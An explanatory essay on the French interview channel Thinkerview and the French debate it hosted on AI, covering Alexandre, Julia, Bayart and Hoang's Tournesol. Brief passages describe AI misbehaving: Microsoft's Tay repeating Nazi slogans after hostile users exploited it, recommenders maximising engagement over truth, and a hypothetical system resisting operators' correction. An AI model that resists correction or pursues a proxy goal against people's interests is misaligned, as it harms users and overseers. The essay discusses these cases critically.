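# Thinkerview's long French interviews on artificial intelligence and its dangers

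## The channel, its interviewer and its way of interviewing

Thinkerview is a French interview channel on YouTube, with a website and an audio podcast. It publishes long, unedited conversations between a guest, or sometimes several, and an interviewer who goes by Sky and never appears on screen. Its guests have included physicists, bankers, former spies, lawyers, journalists and politicians, and since 2017 some have discussed artificial intelligence. Thinkerview's website sorts the interviews under nine headings, including geopolitics, finance, terrorism and the environment. Artificial intelligence has no heading of its own, and the nearest is "Internet / Technologies".

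### From a small channel to a million subscribers

Thinkerview's YouTube channel opened at the end of 2012, and its first interviews followed in 2013. *Searching for Sky* (2023), an essay by the journalist Zak Vescera on the ethics of Sky's anonymity, gives 2013 as the start. The channel posted few interviews at first, then more. By the end of November 2018 it had posted 126, ranging from 16 to 140 minutes.

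Thinkerview reached a wider audience with the Yellow Vests, whose protests began in late 2018 against fuel taxes and later demanded democratic reform from Emmanuel Macron's government. The movement drew supporters from both ends of the political spectrum, and the channel interviewed some people close to it at length. Vescera, citing *Le Monde*, reports that the channel grew from 200,000 to 310,000 subscribers within a year. François Boulo, a spokesman for the movement, said on Thinkerview that the channel had in some ways fulfilled the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's dream of democratising education and information. More prominent guests followed, eventually including Jean-Luc Mélenchon, then leader of the far-left party La France insoumise.

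Thinkerview had more than 1.1 million subscribers by 2023. It gained about seven times as many after the Yellow Vest surge as during it, so the protests, which usually get the credit for the channel's rise, perhaps get a little too much.

Sky attributes the demand to the failure of the press. "In France today, the news has become counterproductive," he told the magazine *Les Inrockuptibles*, and he blames the loss of trust in journalism on reporting he finds incurious, lazy and partisan. Vescera cites Pew Research Center survey figures that give Sky's view some support. In 2019 only 28% of French adults called the media very important to the functioning of democracy, the lowest share in the eight European countries Pew polled. But 66% of respondents aged 18 to 29 thought the news media did a somewhat or very good job, which fits less well with the idea that young people are abandoning the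 press in disgust.

### What happens in an interview

Thinkerview announces the guest, date and time of an interview, often under a title that ends in a question mark. The writer François Bégaudeau, for example, was due to discuss the Yellow Vests, populism and the bourgeoisie live at 8 p.m. on 18 February 2019. The channel calls its followers a community, and they can propose questions.

The guest sits alone in a plain grey chair, while Sky stays off camera and the audience only hears his voice. Besides the subject in the title, he asks guests about their jobs, income, activism, and political and philosophical background. These personal questions recur from one guest to the next and help viewers judge the other answers. Knowing who pays a guest's salary, for example, makes it a bit easier to judge what they say about their industry.

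Vescera describes the interviews as loose conversations that move from the media to espionage to climate change, in which experts can develop a line of thought without interruption. By 2023 the average interview lasted about two hours, slightly shorter than the longest one from the channel's first six years. Nobody edits the recordings, so digressions and mistakes stay in.

An extreme case is Sky's interview with Mélenchon during a presidential campaign, which lasted nearly five hours. Late in the night, Mélenchon began describing his cottage and its garden, lost his place and admitted that he no longer knew what they were talking about. When he remarked that it was half past one in the morning, Sky, who had more questions, called this nonsense and said it was only 1:17.

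A politician can get through eight minutes of television on prepared lines, but probably not five hours. A long interview also lets a researcher with a complicated argument set out the steps as well as the conclusion. But the format also suits a guest with a damaged reputation, who has two unedited hours to present a different self. Which effect dominates depends mostly on how well the interviewer follows up.

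*La redécouverte d'un ethos journalistique avec la chaîne YouTube Thinkerview* (2019), a journal article that applies discourse analysis to the channel, places it in a community of "critical hackers". According to the article, the long interviews win a loyal audience, which gradually brings its own themes and habits into the critical handling of information. This is close to what scholars call alternative journalism, in which people outside the established media try to expose what those media leave out. Sky fits the description, as a former computer hacker with no formal training in journalism.

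### What the channel sets out to do

Thinkerview publishes three aims on its website:

- to put ideas and arguments to the test by finding their flaws and limits;
- to listen to points of view that get little media coverage, and so widen the audience's own;
- to grasp the full complexity of the world's present and future problems.

The description on its podcast page, Apple Podcasts' *Thinkerview*, is shorter and more combative: unformatted interviews and perspectives "in a world of redacted information".

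Some outsiders accept the channel's stated aims. The Institut du Numérique Responsable's *Thinkerview* entry, in a toolbox of resources on sustainable computing, recommends the channel to beginners as one that stress-tests arguments and gives airtime to under-represented views. Listeners who reviewed it on Apple Podcasts praise the guests but are more divided about the rest. One listener in 2018 praised the competent speakers and questions that were "sometimes impertinent". Another, in 2021, called the channel indispensable but asked for more variety in the guests' politics, skin colour and sex. These reviews are too few to represent the channel's million subscribers.

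The first two aims conflict more than they appear to in the list. Other journalists have rarely tested the claims of people they rarely interview, so finding the flaws in those claims is left almost entirely to Sky, who seldom interrupts.

### Money and independence

In a sentence it credits to Marc Ullmann, Thinkerview describes itself as an independent group that came out of the internet and, unlike most think tanks, is not beholden to political parties or private interests. That description is a fairly definite standard for judging the channel.

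What is known about the channel's funding mostly supports the claim. Its website describes the team as volunteers and asks for donations through Tipeee, a French crowdfunding service. According to Vescera, the channel says that listeners' donations are its only regular income. He also found in public records that it once received a €50,000 grant from what he calls France's national cultural service, though he does not give the year. Such a grant is neither party money nor private money, and a single payment does not contradict the channel's statement about regular income. But it is slightly at odds with the image of a project that owes nothing to institutions.

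Political independence is harder to establish. Sky calls himself apolitical and says he deliberately spoils his ballot, and *Le Monde* in 2019 judged his ideology "unclassifiable". The range of guests is consistent with that. But even if the channel is free from parties and owners, it lives on donations and so has a reason to keep its donors happy, and a large part of its early audience arrived with a protest movement. It is unclear whether this has shaped the choice of guests.

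Vescera compares Sky with Joe Rogan, the American podcaster, whom critics also accuse of letting outlandish claims pass. Reporters can look up Rogan's affiliations and business interests, and people who disagree with him can challenge him by name. With Sky, they have an editorial board listed by the channel, some public records and his word. The claim of independence may well be true, but the audience has to trust Sky on the points that depend on him.

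### Anonymity

Sky guards his identity closely. He rarely answers press requests, and once told a journalist that he usually reserves interviews for students with a research project. Reporters who interview him must agree to take no photographs, print nothing that might identify him and ask nothing about his past. He lets his own guests talk almost without limit, but cuts them off when they allude to his identity.

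Fabrice Epelboin, who teaches at Sciences Po in Paris, defended Sky's secrecy to the magazine *Marianne*, calling it a typical hacker's habit meant "to not put anyone else in danger". He had known Sky for years without ever asking his surname.

Vescera notes that anonymous publishing has a long history. During the French Revolution, writers published newspapers under pseudonyms to escape reprisals, and journalists under repressive governments still do. But he doubts that France today is that repressive, and adds that the revolutionary papers often printed fabrications for political ends. He acknowledges problems with press freedom in France, where Reporters Without Borders counted more than 80 journalists who suffered police violence while covering the Yellow Vest protests. Still, he concludes that Sky's anonymity looks like a preference.

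Epelboin's defence plausibly explains where the habit comes from, but it is weaker as a justification. The guests appear on camera under their own names, so Sky's secrecy does not protect them, and it is not obvious who else a public interview would endanger. Secrecy could protect Sky or his colleagues from harassment, a real concern for anyone with a million subscribers, but that is a different argument from Epelboin's. Sky asks his guests about their salaries, yet his secrecy prevents viewers from checking whether he has conflicts of interest himself.

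### Checking the facts afterwards

Thinkerview does not fact-check its interviews during the broadcast. A journalist at the public broadcaster Franceinfo, cited by Vescera, argues that this lends credibility to views that do not deserve it. The channel's answer is CaptainFact, a website where volunteers check statements made in online videos and attach sources. Thinkerview has used it since 2018 and links to it from its own site.

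The French developer Benjamin Piouffle created CaptainFact in 2016. A call for design help from the following year, Open Source Design's *Help fight misinformation with your design* (2017), presents it as a cross between Wikipedia, for the sourcing, and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, for its system of reputation and achievements. Civic Tech Field Guide's *CaptainFact* (2022), a directory entry, sets out the procedure:

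1. Someone adds a video to the CaptainFact website.
2. Contributors extract individual statements from it.
3. Fact-checkers confirm or refute each statement.
4. People who have installed CaptainFact's browser extension see the results on the YouTube video itself.

The last step is the weak one, because a person who watches on YouTube without the extension, or who listens on Apple Podcasts, sees none of the checks. Vescera dismisses the whole arrangement for this reason. In a 2020 Apple Podcasts review, a listener called the community's fact-checking "reassuring", although the platform does not display it. Checks that people know about but never read might even do some harm, if they lead people to assume that somebody has dealt with the errors.

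Even so, CaptainFact's volunteers have a reasonable argument for their method. During the coronavirus pandemic, board member Basile Asti told The Trusted Web's *Misinformation Fighting Directory* that no central fact-checking department could cope with the amount of misinformation published each day, and that citizens' projects therefore have a place beside professional ones. At the time the association had around 30 members, all working remotely, and help from other returning contributors, which is a small group for a channel whose interviews last about two hours each.

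The method also works better for recorded facts than for predictions. A volunteer can find a source for a budget figure or the date of a law, but no source can yet confirm or refute a forecast or a claim about what machines will never be able to do. Interviews on artificial intelligence contain many such predictions, and the interviewer's follow-up questions are almost the only check on them.

### Who gets the chair

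The most serious complaints concern guests whom Sky did not press. In a 2016 interview, the Belgian essayist Michel Collon asserted that the CIA was training European followers of the Islamic State in camps paid for by Saudi Arabia. He offered no proof, and Sky did not ask for any. Vescera also objects that the channel invited Étienne Chouard, an activist who Vescera believes has long spread conspiracy theories. Vescera acknowledges that many other guests are respected academics and officials.

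A second group of guests represented the Russian state or its media: an aide at the Russian embassy in Paris, a spokesman for the news outlet Sputnik and the head of the French branch of the broadcaster Russia Today. The Sputnik and Russia Today interviews took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Thinkerview can point to its second aim, to hear views that get little coverage. This is a fair defence of inviting Collon or Chouard, though it does not excuse the failure to ask them about evidence. It works less well for Sputnik and Russia Today, which could already reach the French public through their own newsrooms. The better defence is that journalists regularly interview representatives of hostile or secretive governments, but this holds only if the questions are hard. That again depends on how seriously Sky takes the first aim in each interview.

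In 2019 the dispute moved from the guests to Sky himself. Conspiracy Watch, a French non-profit that monitors conspiracy theories, published a photograph of a Paris dinner hosted by the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, and identified one of the diners as Sky. He has neither confirmed nor denied this. He accused Conspiracy Watch of promoting "guilt by association", and said that if he had been there, it was to persuade Lavrov to come on the programme. Plenty of reporters would accept a dinner invitation for that reason, but because Sky is anonymous, viewers have very little public record against which to judge his explanation.

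## 2017 to 2019: is artificial intelligence a threat, or does it not exist?

Laurent Alexandre, a urological surgeon who co-founded the health website Doctissimo, published *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The war of intelligences") in the autumn of 2017 and appeared on Thinkerview a few weeks later. The channel's page for the episode, *Laurent Alexandre* (2017), announces a live broadcast at 10:30 a.m. on 8 November and links to CaptainFact, but has no transcript or record of Sky's questions.

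Alexandre already had a large audience. In February 2017, L'Obs' *10 choses à savoir sur Laurent Alexandre, gourou de l'intelligence artificielle* reported that a video of him speaking about AI at the French Senate had reached 1.25 million views on Facebook. Thinkerview's aim of hearing people the media neglect therefore hardly explains why it invited him. Its aim of finding the flaws in arguments is a much better explanation, because some steps in his long argument are far weaker than others.

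### Cheap machines and unequal brains

Alexandre set the argument out in the book and, at about the same time, in an interview with Nicolas Miailhe, *The Geopolitics of AI and Robotics*. It runs roughly like this:

1. Machine intelligence becomes almost free, while human intelligence stays scarce and expensive.
2. Human intelligence is also unequal, so the people with the least of it fall behind first.
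3. Schools cannot close the gap, because genes fix most of the difference before birth.
4. Societies therefore turn to technology, and select or augment brains.
5. Meanwhile American and Chinese companies own the machines, and Europe depends on them.

The claim about Europe has the most evidence behind it and the claim about augmentation the least.

In 2017, anyone with a smartphone could already use some forms of machine intelligence for free, such as search, translation and voice recognition. Alexandre extrapolates from these to skilled professional work. Picard (2018), an emeritus professor of neuroradiology, relays some of his forecasts in *La Guerre des Intelligences*, a review of Alexandre's book. Alexandre predicts that orthodontists will disappear in 2030, because software can turn an electronic impression of the teeth into a set of transparent aligners within minutes. He also expects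 doctors to have roughly the role that nurses have today, and medical power to pass to the designers of the software. Picard finds these forecasts impressive and probably exaggerated.

Alexandre was calmer about employment than his reputation suggests. He told Miailhe that general-purpose robots would not be widespread before 2030, because robots improve more slowly than software, and that it would take many years to replace a cleaner. He also expected new professions, which nobody can list in advance, but he worried about who would get them. If AI is nearly free, he argued, there is room for people who are flexible, enterprising and creative, and not everyone is. But he was guessing what these jobs would require, since by his own account nobody can describe them yet.

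### IQ and heredity

Alexandre calls intelligence the mother of all inequalities. Picard reports that Alexandre's evidence includes a 14-year gap in life expectancy between people with low and very high IQs. This correlation does not show that IQ causes the gap, because childhood poverty can both lower test scores and shorten lives. IQ would then be partly a result of the inequality that Alexandre uses it to explain. Picard adds that Alexandre knows that IQ is a mediocre measure but still bases a large part of his argument on it.

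Alexandre bases his claim about schools on heredity. He writes that DNA determines at least half of our intelligence, that family and school share a minority of the rest, and that school is an obsolete technology since "everything happens before birth". This misuses heritability, which describes differences within a population at a given time. A figure of 50% means that genetic differences account for half of the variation in scores among those people, not that half of any one person's intelligence comes from DNA. It also does not limit what better schooling could do. Height is highly heritable, yet whole populations grew taller as their diet improved.

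Some of Alexandre's own figures also contradict the slogan about birth. He writes that the average French IQ fell by four points between 1990 and 2009, that regular cannabis use lowers IQ by eight points, and that installing latrines raises a population's IQ as surely as schooling does, because it reduces infections that harm children's brains. A country's gene pool barely changes in 19 years, so if these figures are right, environment matters a great deal and the slogan is wrong. Picard says more mildly that such facts must qualify the claims about DNA.

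### From schools to implants

Even if schools cannot close the gap, it does not follow that societies will alter brains. They could make income and status depend less on intelligence, which Alexandre partly concedes when he says that the least talented will need help. The book even describes a possible guaranteed minimum for the "cognitively inferior". He adds the political premise that democracy will not survive the current gaps in IQ, but he offers no real evidence for it, and democracies have survived such gaps so far.

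Alexandre expected brain-computer interfaces to speed up the whole process over the following 20 years. He cited Neuralink, then a new start-up of Elon Musk's, and was extrapolating from the company's plans.

Alexandre has a more interesting argument against the obvious alternative, in which machines handle the data and people specialise in care. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that trading partners gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively best. Alexandre accepts this logic for a single business but calls it suicidal for humanity as a whole, because people would hand over the technology on which power depends to machines that may not always share their aims. In his example, AI processes the genetic data of children with leukaemia while kind nurses hold their hands. He thinks this kindness is essential but no defence. The argument does not depend on IQ or heredity,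 which makes it stronger than most of his others. But he says that hostile AI might emerge in "20, 200 or 2,000 years", which is candid about the uncertainty but gives little reason to start augmenting brains now.

Alexandre's opponents mostly attacked the ethics of augmentation. In a debate reported by Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018), the biologist Jacques Testart called transhumanism "an infantile ideology" and equated it with eugenics. Alexandre did not deny the connection, and said that in vitro fertilisation could serve either medicine or augmentation. Testart thought most transhumanist promises were empty but expected them to affect society anyway, so showing that the technology works would not be enough to answer him.

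Alexandre did want limits. Gènéthique's *Transhumanism the real danger for the future of mankind is the commercialisation* summarises a *Figaro Magazine* debate of 1 December 2017, in which he asked for international regulation to prevent "transhumanist nomadism", where people would go wherever the rules were loosest. His opponent, Jean-Marie Le Méné, doubted that legislators would resist. Alexandre had already given a reason to doubt his own proposal when he told Miailhe that competition between states and companies makes AI extremely hard to regulate. States that compete over AI would presumably compete over enhanced brains too.

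Alexandre's claim about Europe is more solid. In 2017 none of the AI giants was European, and he could name French talent that had left, such as Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook. His explanation is more doubtful. He blamed three decades of political blindness, a preference for protecting consumers over building an industry, and 28 national data laws that divided what should have been one market. A fragmented market plausibly did hold companies back. But American companies also had far more venture capital and a huge home market in one language, and it is hard to say how much looser privacy rules would have changed.

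### Villani and the money of 2018

On 5 December 2017, four weeks after Alexandre, Sky interviewed Cédric Villani, a mathematician and Fields Medal winner who had entered parliament that June with Macron's party. Villani was preparing a report on AI strategy at the government's request. TheTVDB's *Cédric Villani* (2020), a catalogue entry, gives the length as 79 minutes and the subject as artificial intelligence and its prospects, but doesn't describe the questions or answers. The best guide to Villani's thinking that winter is his report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* ("Giving meaning to artificial intelligence"), published in late March 2018.

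Like Alexandre, Villani thought that Europe was behind and that data explained much of the American and Chinese lead. But Alexandre wanted to free companies to collect and exploit data on an industrial scale, while Villani proposed that the state open its own data and encourage companies and public bodies to pool theirs. Villani wanted to concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defence. He also recommended a network of specialised research institutes and much higher pay for young scientists, to counter the emigration that Alexandre complained about.

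The two men differed most on jobs and ethics. Villani recommended a public laboratory to study how work was changing and to direct training towards the people most exposed. His answer to inequality was therefore still education, which Alexandre thought insufficient. Villani also wanted a national ethics committee for digital technology and experts able to audit algorithms.

Macron presented the resulting strategy at the Collège de France on 29 March 2018 and promised €1.5 billion of public money by 2022, or about €300 million a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent more than $16 billion on research and development in 2017. The French money could fund institutes and doctoral students, but not the European digital giant Alexandre was asking for.

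Two days after the speech, the computer scientist Laurence Devillers, who had worked with Villani, defended this approach at a public debate at the Sorbonne. *À quand un Nobel pour une Intelligence artificielle ?* (2018), a transcript by the French free-software association April, records her argument that ethics would give France economic leverage against Asia and the United States. She also wanted laboratories where citizens could try the systems, and expected a great many new jobs. Jean Ponce, a computer vision specialist on the same panel, was uneasy with the talk of ethical machines. He thought the ethical problems arose with programmers, manufacturers and politicians, since an algorithm can only solve the problem it is given. This is a fair warning about the strategy's vocabulary, but less of an objection to audits, which are one way to find out what programmers and manufacturers have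 done.

### Bayart: statistics that belong to somebody

The third panellist was Benjamin Bayart, a co-founder of the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net. This section reports the views he gave at the Sorbonne; no Thinkerview interview with him on AI is confirmed for this period.

Bayart described AI as a computer that does statistics and uses them to do work. He said two kinds of talk hid this from the public: fantasies about machines overtaking us, and business talk, with tens of billions at stake. Truly intelligent machines would overtake us, he said, just as God would if he returned to earth, but nothing suggested that either was imminent. In his view, the fantasies and the business talk had together displaced political discussion of AI.

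He used "politics" to mean ownership and control. Website visitors who prove they are human by picking out road signs in a picture are labelling images, unpaid, for a company that trains its systems on the answers and owns the result. Software also fixes rules that people could once negotiate. A form that accepts only "Mr" or "Mrs" and requires a first name and a surname imposes a Western norm on everyone who fills it in. When hospitals computerised their records, Bayart expected fewer lost files, but he then heard doctors at a psychiatric congress welcome the chance to time how long nurses took to wash patients.

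Bayart was just as blunt about bias. He said that a system trained only on white faces will fail to recognise other faces, and that engineers can correct this with better pictures. But data that represented humanity perfectly would still be sexist and racist, because humanity is. If engineers cleaned the data to match an ethical ideal, he argued, the machine would no longer understand the people who talk to it. Devillers replied that measurement also exposes discrimination that people deny. Both can be right, because people can use biased data to detect prejudice without training a machine to repeat it.

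Bayart was less convincing on what machines will never do. He said that somebody would eventually compute intelligence if we had a mathematical model of it, but that nobody has one. Programmers wrote equations for chess and later for go, but each time they had captured the game and not intelligence. However, machine learning often works without such a model. Ponce had just explained that a program is given many labelled images and adjusts its parameters until it predicts the labels well. Nobody has to write down what a dog is. So our failure to define intelligence is weak evidence that we cannot build it, although it makes it harder to know whether we have.

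### Ganascia against the singularity

Ponce told the same audience that he saw no evidence that the singularity was any closer than it had been 20 years earlier. The fullest French case for this view was *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), a book by the computer scientist and philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia. He is a reference point in this debate but not a confirmed guest of Thinkerview.

Believers in the singularity usually start from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Ganascia objects that this is an industry trend, not a law of nature, so we can't assume it will continue indefinitely. More computing power also doesn't by itself give a machine its own aims. According to Visionary Marketing (2024), he regards the singularity as an offshoot of transhumanism and advises people to be wary of the humans behind AI and to keep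 control of the machine. Bayart's point about ownership leads to much the same advice.

The objection to Moore's law is stronger against predictions that date the singularity by extending a curve than against the idea of superintelligence in general. As Visionary Marketing points out, "singularity" and "superintelligence" are not interchangeable. Machines could slowly surpass human ability through decades of ordinary research, without any runaway improvement. A machine with no aims of its own may also still pursue badly chosen aims that people gave it.

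### Julia's three claims

In January 2019 Luc Julia, a sceptic from inside the industry, reached a wider public with his book *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist") (Julia and Khayat, 2019). Julia, one of the inventors of Apple's voice assistant Siri, was by then a vice-president at Samsung and ran its AI laboratory in Paris. No Thinkerview interview with him has a confirmed date in these years, so this section has no questions from Sky to report and takes Julia's argument from the book and from what he said elsewhere.

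Julia traces the field's name to a misunderstanding at the Dartmouth conference of 1956. He argues that AI systems apply rules and data that people give them and do not create anything. In a later interview, Interactions UTC's *Targeting intelligent AI regulation*, he explains that the artificial intelligence that does not exist is the kind "that works like ours", and puts today's systems in the same family as the abacus and Pascal's calculating machine.

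Julia also claims that each system handles only one task and needs far more data and energy to learn it than a person does. Ponce's account of machine learning supports him, at least for the systems of the time. They work only on cases that resemble their training data, so a car trained in sunshine may fail in snow. Julia went further and told franceinfo, in a piece by Colombain (2019), *Nouveau monde. Luc Julia*, that the self-driving car "will never exist". This is a much riskier statement than a complaint about a name, because anyone can check whether self-driving cars are on the roads.

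Julia also claims that fear of machines taking power is misplaced. In the abstract for his talk *There is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence*, he blames unrealistic promises for letting "a few charlatans" spread such fears, and warns that the resulting disappointment could lead people to abandon the research.

This does not follow from the claim about the name. Whether a system deserves to be called intelligent is a question about words, or at most about its inner workings, while danger depends on what it does and what people connect it to. The Sorbonne panel discussed a modest example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter and within a day was repeating Nazi slogans. Devillers blamed the engineers' decision to reward replies that kept people talking, as inflammatory ones did. Ponce added that hostile users had deliberately exploited Tay's weaknesses.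 Nobody on the panel thought Tay understood anything. Its behaviour was very far from a seizure of power, but it shows that a machine can act against its makers' intentions without thinking as people do.

The claim that AI systems are narrow supports Julia's position better, because a program that only recognises cats cannot run a country. But the claim describes the systems of 2019, and people mostly fear later ones. The amount of data and energy these systems need makes them expensive, but rich companies can afford them. To conclude that there is no danger because AI is narrow today, Julia must also assume either that narrow tools will stay narrow however much data and computing power they receive, or that people will stay in control even if the tools become more general.

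Evidence could support either premise. Experiments might find that performance levels off as systems grow, or that skill at one task does not carry over to others. Tests might show that operators can reliably stop and correct a very capable system, even when resisting would help it complete its task. Without such evidence, Julia can justifiably say only that the alarm is unproven, not that it is misplaced. He has not softened the slogan since, and still compared AI to a calculator in an interview with 31C (2026).

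### Alexandre and Julia side by side

| | Alexandre | Julia |
|---|---|---|
| What is AI? | The industrial production of intelligence, and the future source of all power | A set of tools, each for one task |
| How fast does it move? | Explosively in software, more slowly in robots | Tools improve, but some promises, such as the self-driving car, never come true |
| Who is in danger? | The least adaptable people first, then Europe, and one day perhaps the species | Research, if false promises and fear discredit it |
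| What should France do? | Free up data, build digital giants, appoint leaders who understand technology | Keep up the research, drop the fantasies, regulate particular uses |

Alexandre and Julia disagree less about the machines of their day than their slogans suggest. Alexandre told Miailhe that AI was "non-existent in psychological and emotional terms", and Julia could have agreed. But Alexandre considered the limits of 2017 temporary, while Julia treats those of 2019 as inherent in such systems. Both are extrapolating, and Julia's "never" needs at least as much support as Alexandre's date of 2030.

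Each man also had a commercial interest in his position. Alexandre's books and lectures depended on the upheaval being close, and Julia worked for a company that wanted the public to feel comfortable with its devices. Sky's usual questions about a guest's income would have been useful with either man, though the answers would not have shown who was right.

Julia and Alexandre were closer again on what France should do, since neither wanted broad restrictions on the technology. Julia later asked for regulation of particular uses. Alexandre thought that regulating AI would become crucial for international law, but he saw no way to make rival states agree, and he gave priority to Europe's lack of data and companies. Their disagreement about inequality mattered more for policy. If Alexandre was right about heredity, Villani's training programmes would not help the people they were meant for,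 and Julia, who saw AI only as a set of tools, had little to say about them.

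## Interviews on algorithms in daily use and who controls them

Thinkerview discussed who controls computer systems several years before its first interviews on artificial intelligence. Podm8's episode catalogue, *Thinkerview Vidéos*, lists an interview on 2 July 2013 with Éric Filiol, a cryptanalyst formerly of French foreign intelligence, and one two days later with Jérémie Zimmermann, a co-founder of La Quadrature du Net. Edward Snowden had begun exposing American mass surveillance a month earlier. Both men returned on 10 February 2014 for an episode titled with the question of whether we were heading for a "cyber dictatorship".

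Benjamin Bayart's interview on net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike, followed on 28 April 2014. Rephonic's *Thinkerview Vidéos* lists another, undated interview with him. Neither catalogue records Sky's questions. Net neutrality is a fairly clear rule for companies that carry data, but it helps much less with platforms such as YouTube, which have to rank videos.

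From about 2019, that ranking and other systems already in use became a larger part of the French debate on AI. Lê Nguyên Hoang, Gaspard Koenig, Aurélie Jean, Tariq Krim, Asma Mhalla and Éric Sadin each made a distinctive argument about them. Their appearances on Thinkerview are unconfirmed, so this section draws on their books, articles and interviews elsewhere and includes no questions from Sky.

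### Hoang: a machine with the wrong objective

According to Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, Hoang is a mathematician who worked on AI security at MIT and at EPFL in Lausanne, and his YouTube channel, Science4All, has more than 220,000 subscribers. Kaufmann (2019), in *L'attention est devenue le nouveau pétrole*, quotes him as saying that companies such as Instagram now pursue attention instead of profit. This is overstated, since Instagram makes money by selling its users' attention to advertisers. But Hoang's main argument depends only on companies pursuing attention, whatever their motive.

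A recommendation system estimates how each viewer will respond to each video and puts the videos with the best predicted response at the top. Suppose a careful video about vaccines has a 10% chance of a click and then holds people for four minutes, while an alarming false one has a 20% chance and holds them for six. The expected viewing times are 0.4 and 1.2 minutes, so a system trained to maximise viewing time ranks the false video higher, with three times the expected viewing time. It has no information about whether either video is true, and it isn't trained to provoke anger. The system then counts the extra views as further evidence that people want such videos, and creators notice what succeeds and make more of it.

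These harms can arise without anyone intending them. Waag's *Science4All*, a guide to Hoang's videos, summarises his argument that platforms choose to optimise for engagement and that this choice produces predictable harms. In EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation*, Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, describes finding that the algorithm recommended more videos for a flat earth than for a round one. He could not persuade his colleagues that this was a problem, and in 2017 he started AlgoTransparency, a project that tracks what such systems recommend. He concluded that fact-checking would be "a losing battle" if the algorithm decides 70% of views. This concern applies to CaptainFact, whose volunteers check one video at a time.

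Hoang considers this an AI safety problem because people give a system a measurable goal that poorly reflects what they want, and the system pursues it very well. Safety researchers worry about the same pattern in more powerful machines. In *Le fabuleux chantier* (2019), written with the computer scientist El Mahdi El Mhamdi, he argued that making AI robustly beneficial was already urgent. The argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or on machines having their own aims, so it is hard to dismiss with Julia's and Ganascia's objections.

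Google's *À propos du système de recommandation de YouTube* (2021) presents the system differently, as a way to connect billions of people with things that inspire, teach or entertain them. It gives the example of the author's eldest son, who understood linear algebra better thanks to animated explanations. The two views are compatible, because the same objective can lead the system to recommend a good mathematics teacher to one viewer and a flat-earther to another.

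### How Tournesol turns comparisons into scores

Hoang's remedy is Tournesol, an association he co-founded and chairs. MyPodcastData's *Le Futurologue* describes it as a participatory research project for democratic recommendation algorithms. Volunteers judge which of two YouTube videos should be recommended more widely, and can also compare them on points such as reliability and clarity. Comparing videos is easier than grading them, because two people who mean different things by seven out of ten can still agree on which video is better.

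The basic statistical model for such data is due to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each video has an unknown score, and the chance that a person prefers video A to video B depends only on the difference between their scores, *a* and *b*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give 50%. To estimate the scores, a computer looks for the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

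Suppose 8 out of 10 volunteers prefer A to B (odds of 4 to 1), and 6 out of 8 prefer B to C (odds of 3 to 1). In this model the difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so A is ahead of B by 1.39 and B is ahead of C by 1.10. If C's score is set at 0, B gets 1.10 and A gets 2.48. The model then predicts that 92% of people would prefer A to C (odds of 12 to 1), although nobody has compared them. Volunteers can therefore rank a large collection without comparing every pair.

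If all ten volunteers had preferred A to B, the best-fitting difference would be infinite. Tournesol avoids this by pulling every score towards zero unless the evidence is strong. It also has volunteers use a slider instead of just choosing one video, so they can express a slight preference. Julien Fageot, Hoang and two colleagues proved that a family of such models always has one best solution, that a video's score rises when a comparison moves in its favour, and that one new comparison can shift the scores only by a limited amount.

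The limit matters because anyone who wants to promote a video has a reason to open an account. Tournesol calculates scores for each volunteer separately and combines them with a variant of the median, giving more weight to accounts it trusts more. If nine volunteers give a video a score of 1 and a saboteur gives it −100, the average falls to −9.1 but the median stays at 1.

These results concern the arithmetic and do not show whether people who follow Tournesol's recommendations end up better informed. The scores can also only be as representative as the volunteers, and people who compare videos for the public good are probably not typical viewers. YouTube's system learns from billions of people who never volunteered, and this breadth is its one real democratic advantage.

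### Do recommendations matter that much?

The evidence against a strong effect is better than Hoang suggests. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues recorded what about 1,200 Americans watched on YouTube in 2020. A small group did most of the viewing of extremist channels. Its members already held resentful views, and usually subscribed to such channels or reached them through links on other sites. YouTube seldom recommended these channels to anyone else. However, YouTube had announced in early 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, so the study is weak evidence about the system Chaslot knew.

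In an experiment during the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Over three months, the users spent less time on the platforms, as Hoang would expect, but their political attitudes hardly changed. They also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so removing the algorithm is not obviously an improvement.

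Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues later got a different result on X. For ten days, they moved posts hostile to political opponents up or down in people's feeds, and feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that which posts a system ranks highly matters more than whether it ranks them at all.

The claim that YouTube turns ordinary viewers into extremists looks weak, at least since 2019. Hoang can reply that small effects add up across billions of people, and that experiments lasting a few weeks don't measure what creators learn to produce over ten years. Both replies are reasonable, but the second is very hard to test.

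### Koenig: advice that is too good

Gaspard Koenig, a liberal philosopher who founded the think tank GenerationLibre, worries about recommendations even when they are good. For *La Fin de l'individu* ("The end of the individual"), published in 2019, he travelled from Cambridge through the United States, China and Israel and back to Paris. ForkLog's *ChatGPT — the Antonym of Wikipedia* reports that he conducted 125 interviews with people including researchers, investors, officials and artists. According to Enjalbert (2019), he concluded that AI threatens free will everywhere he went, under very different political systems.

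Koenig argues that AI will erode our capacity for critical judgement rather than destroy humanity, according to SKEMA Business School's *Conference of Gaspard Koenig*. People already follow an algorithm's choice of film or route without thinking. The advice is usually convenient and often right, so people have little reason to deliberate, and those who stop deliberating get worse at it. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2021), in *Gaspard Kœnig, La fin de l'individu*, traces this concern to Koenig's classical liberalism. A liberal can object to a benevolent system as much as to a malicious one, because both make decisions for people.

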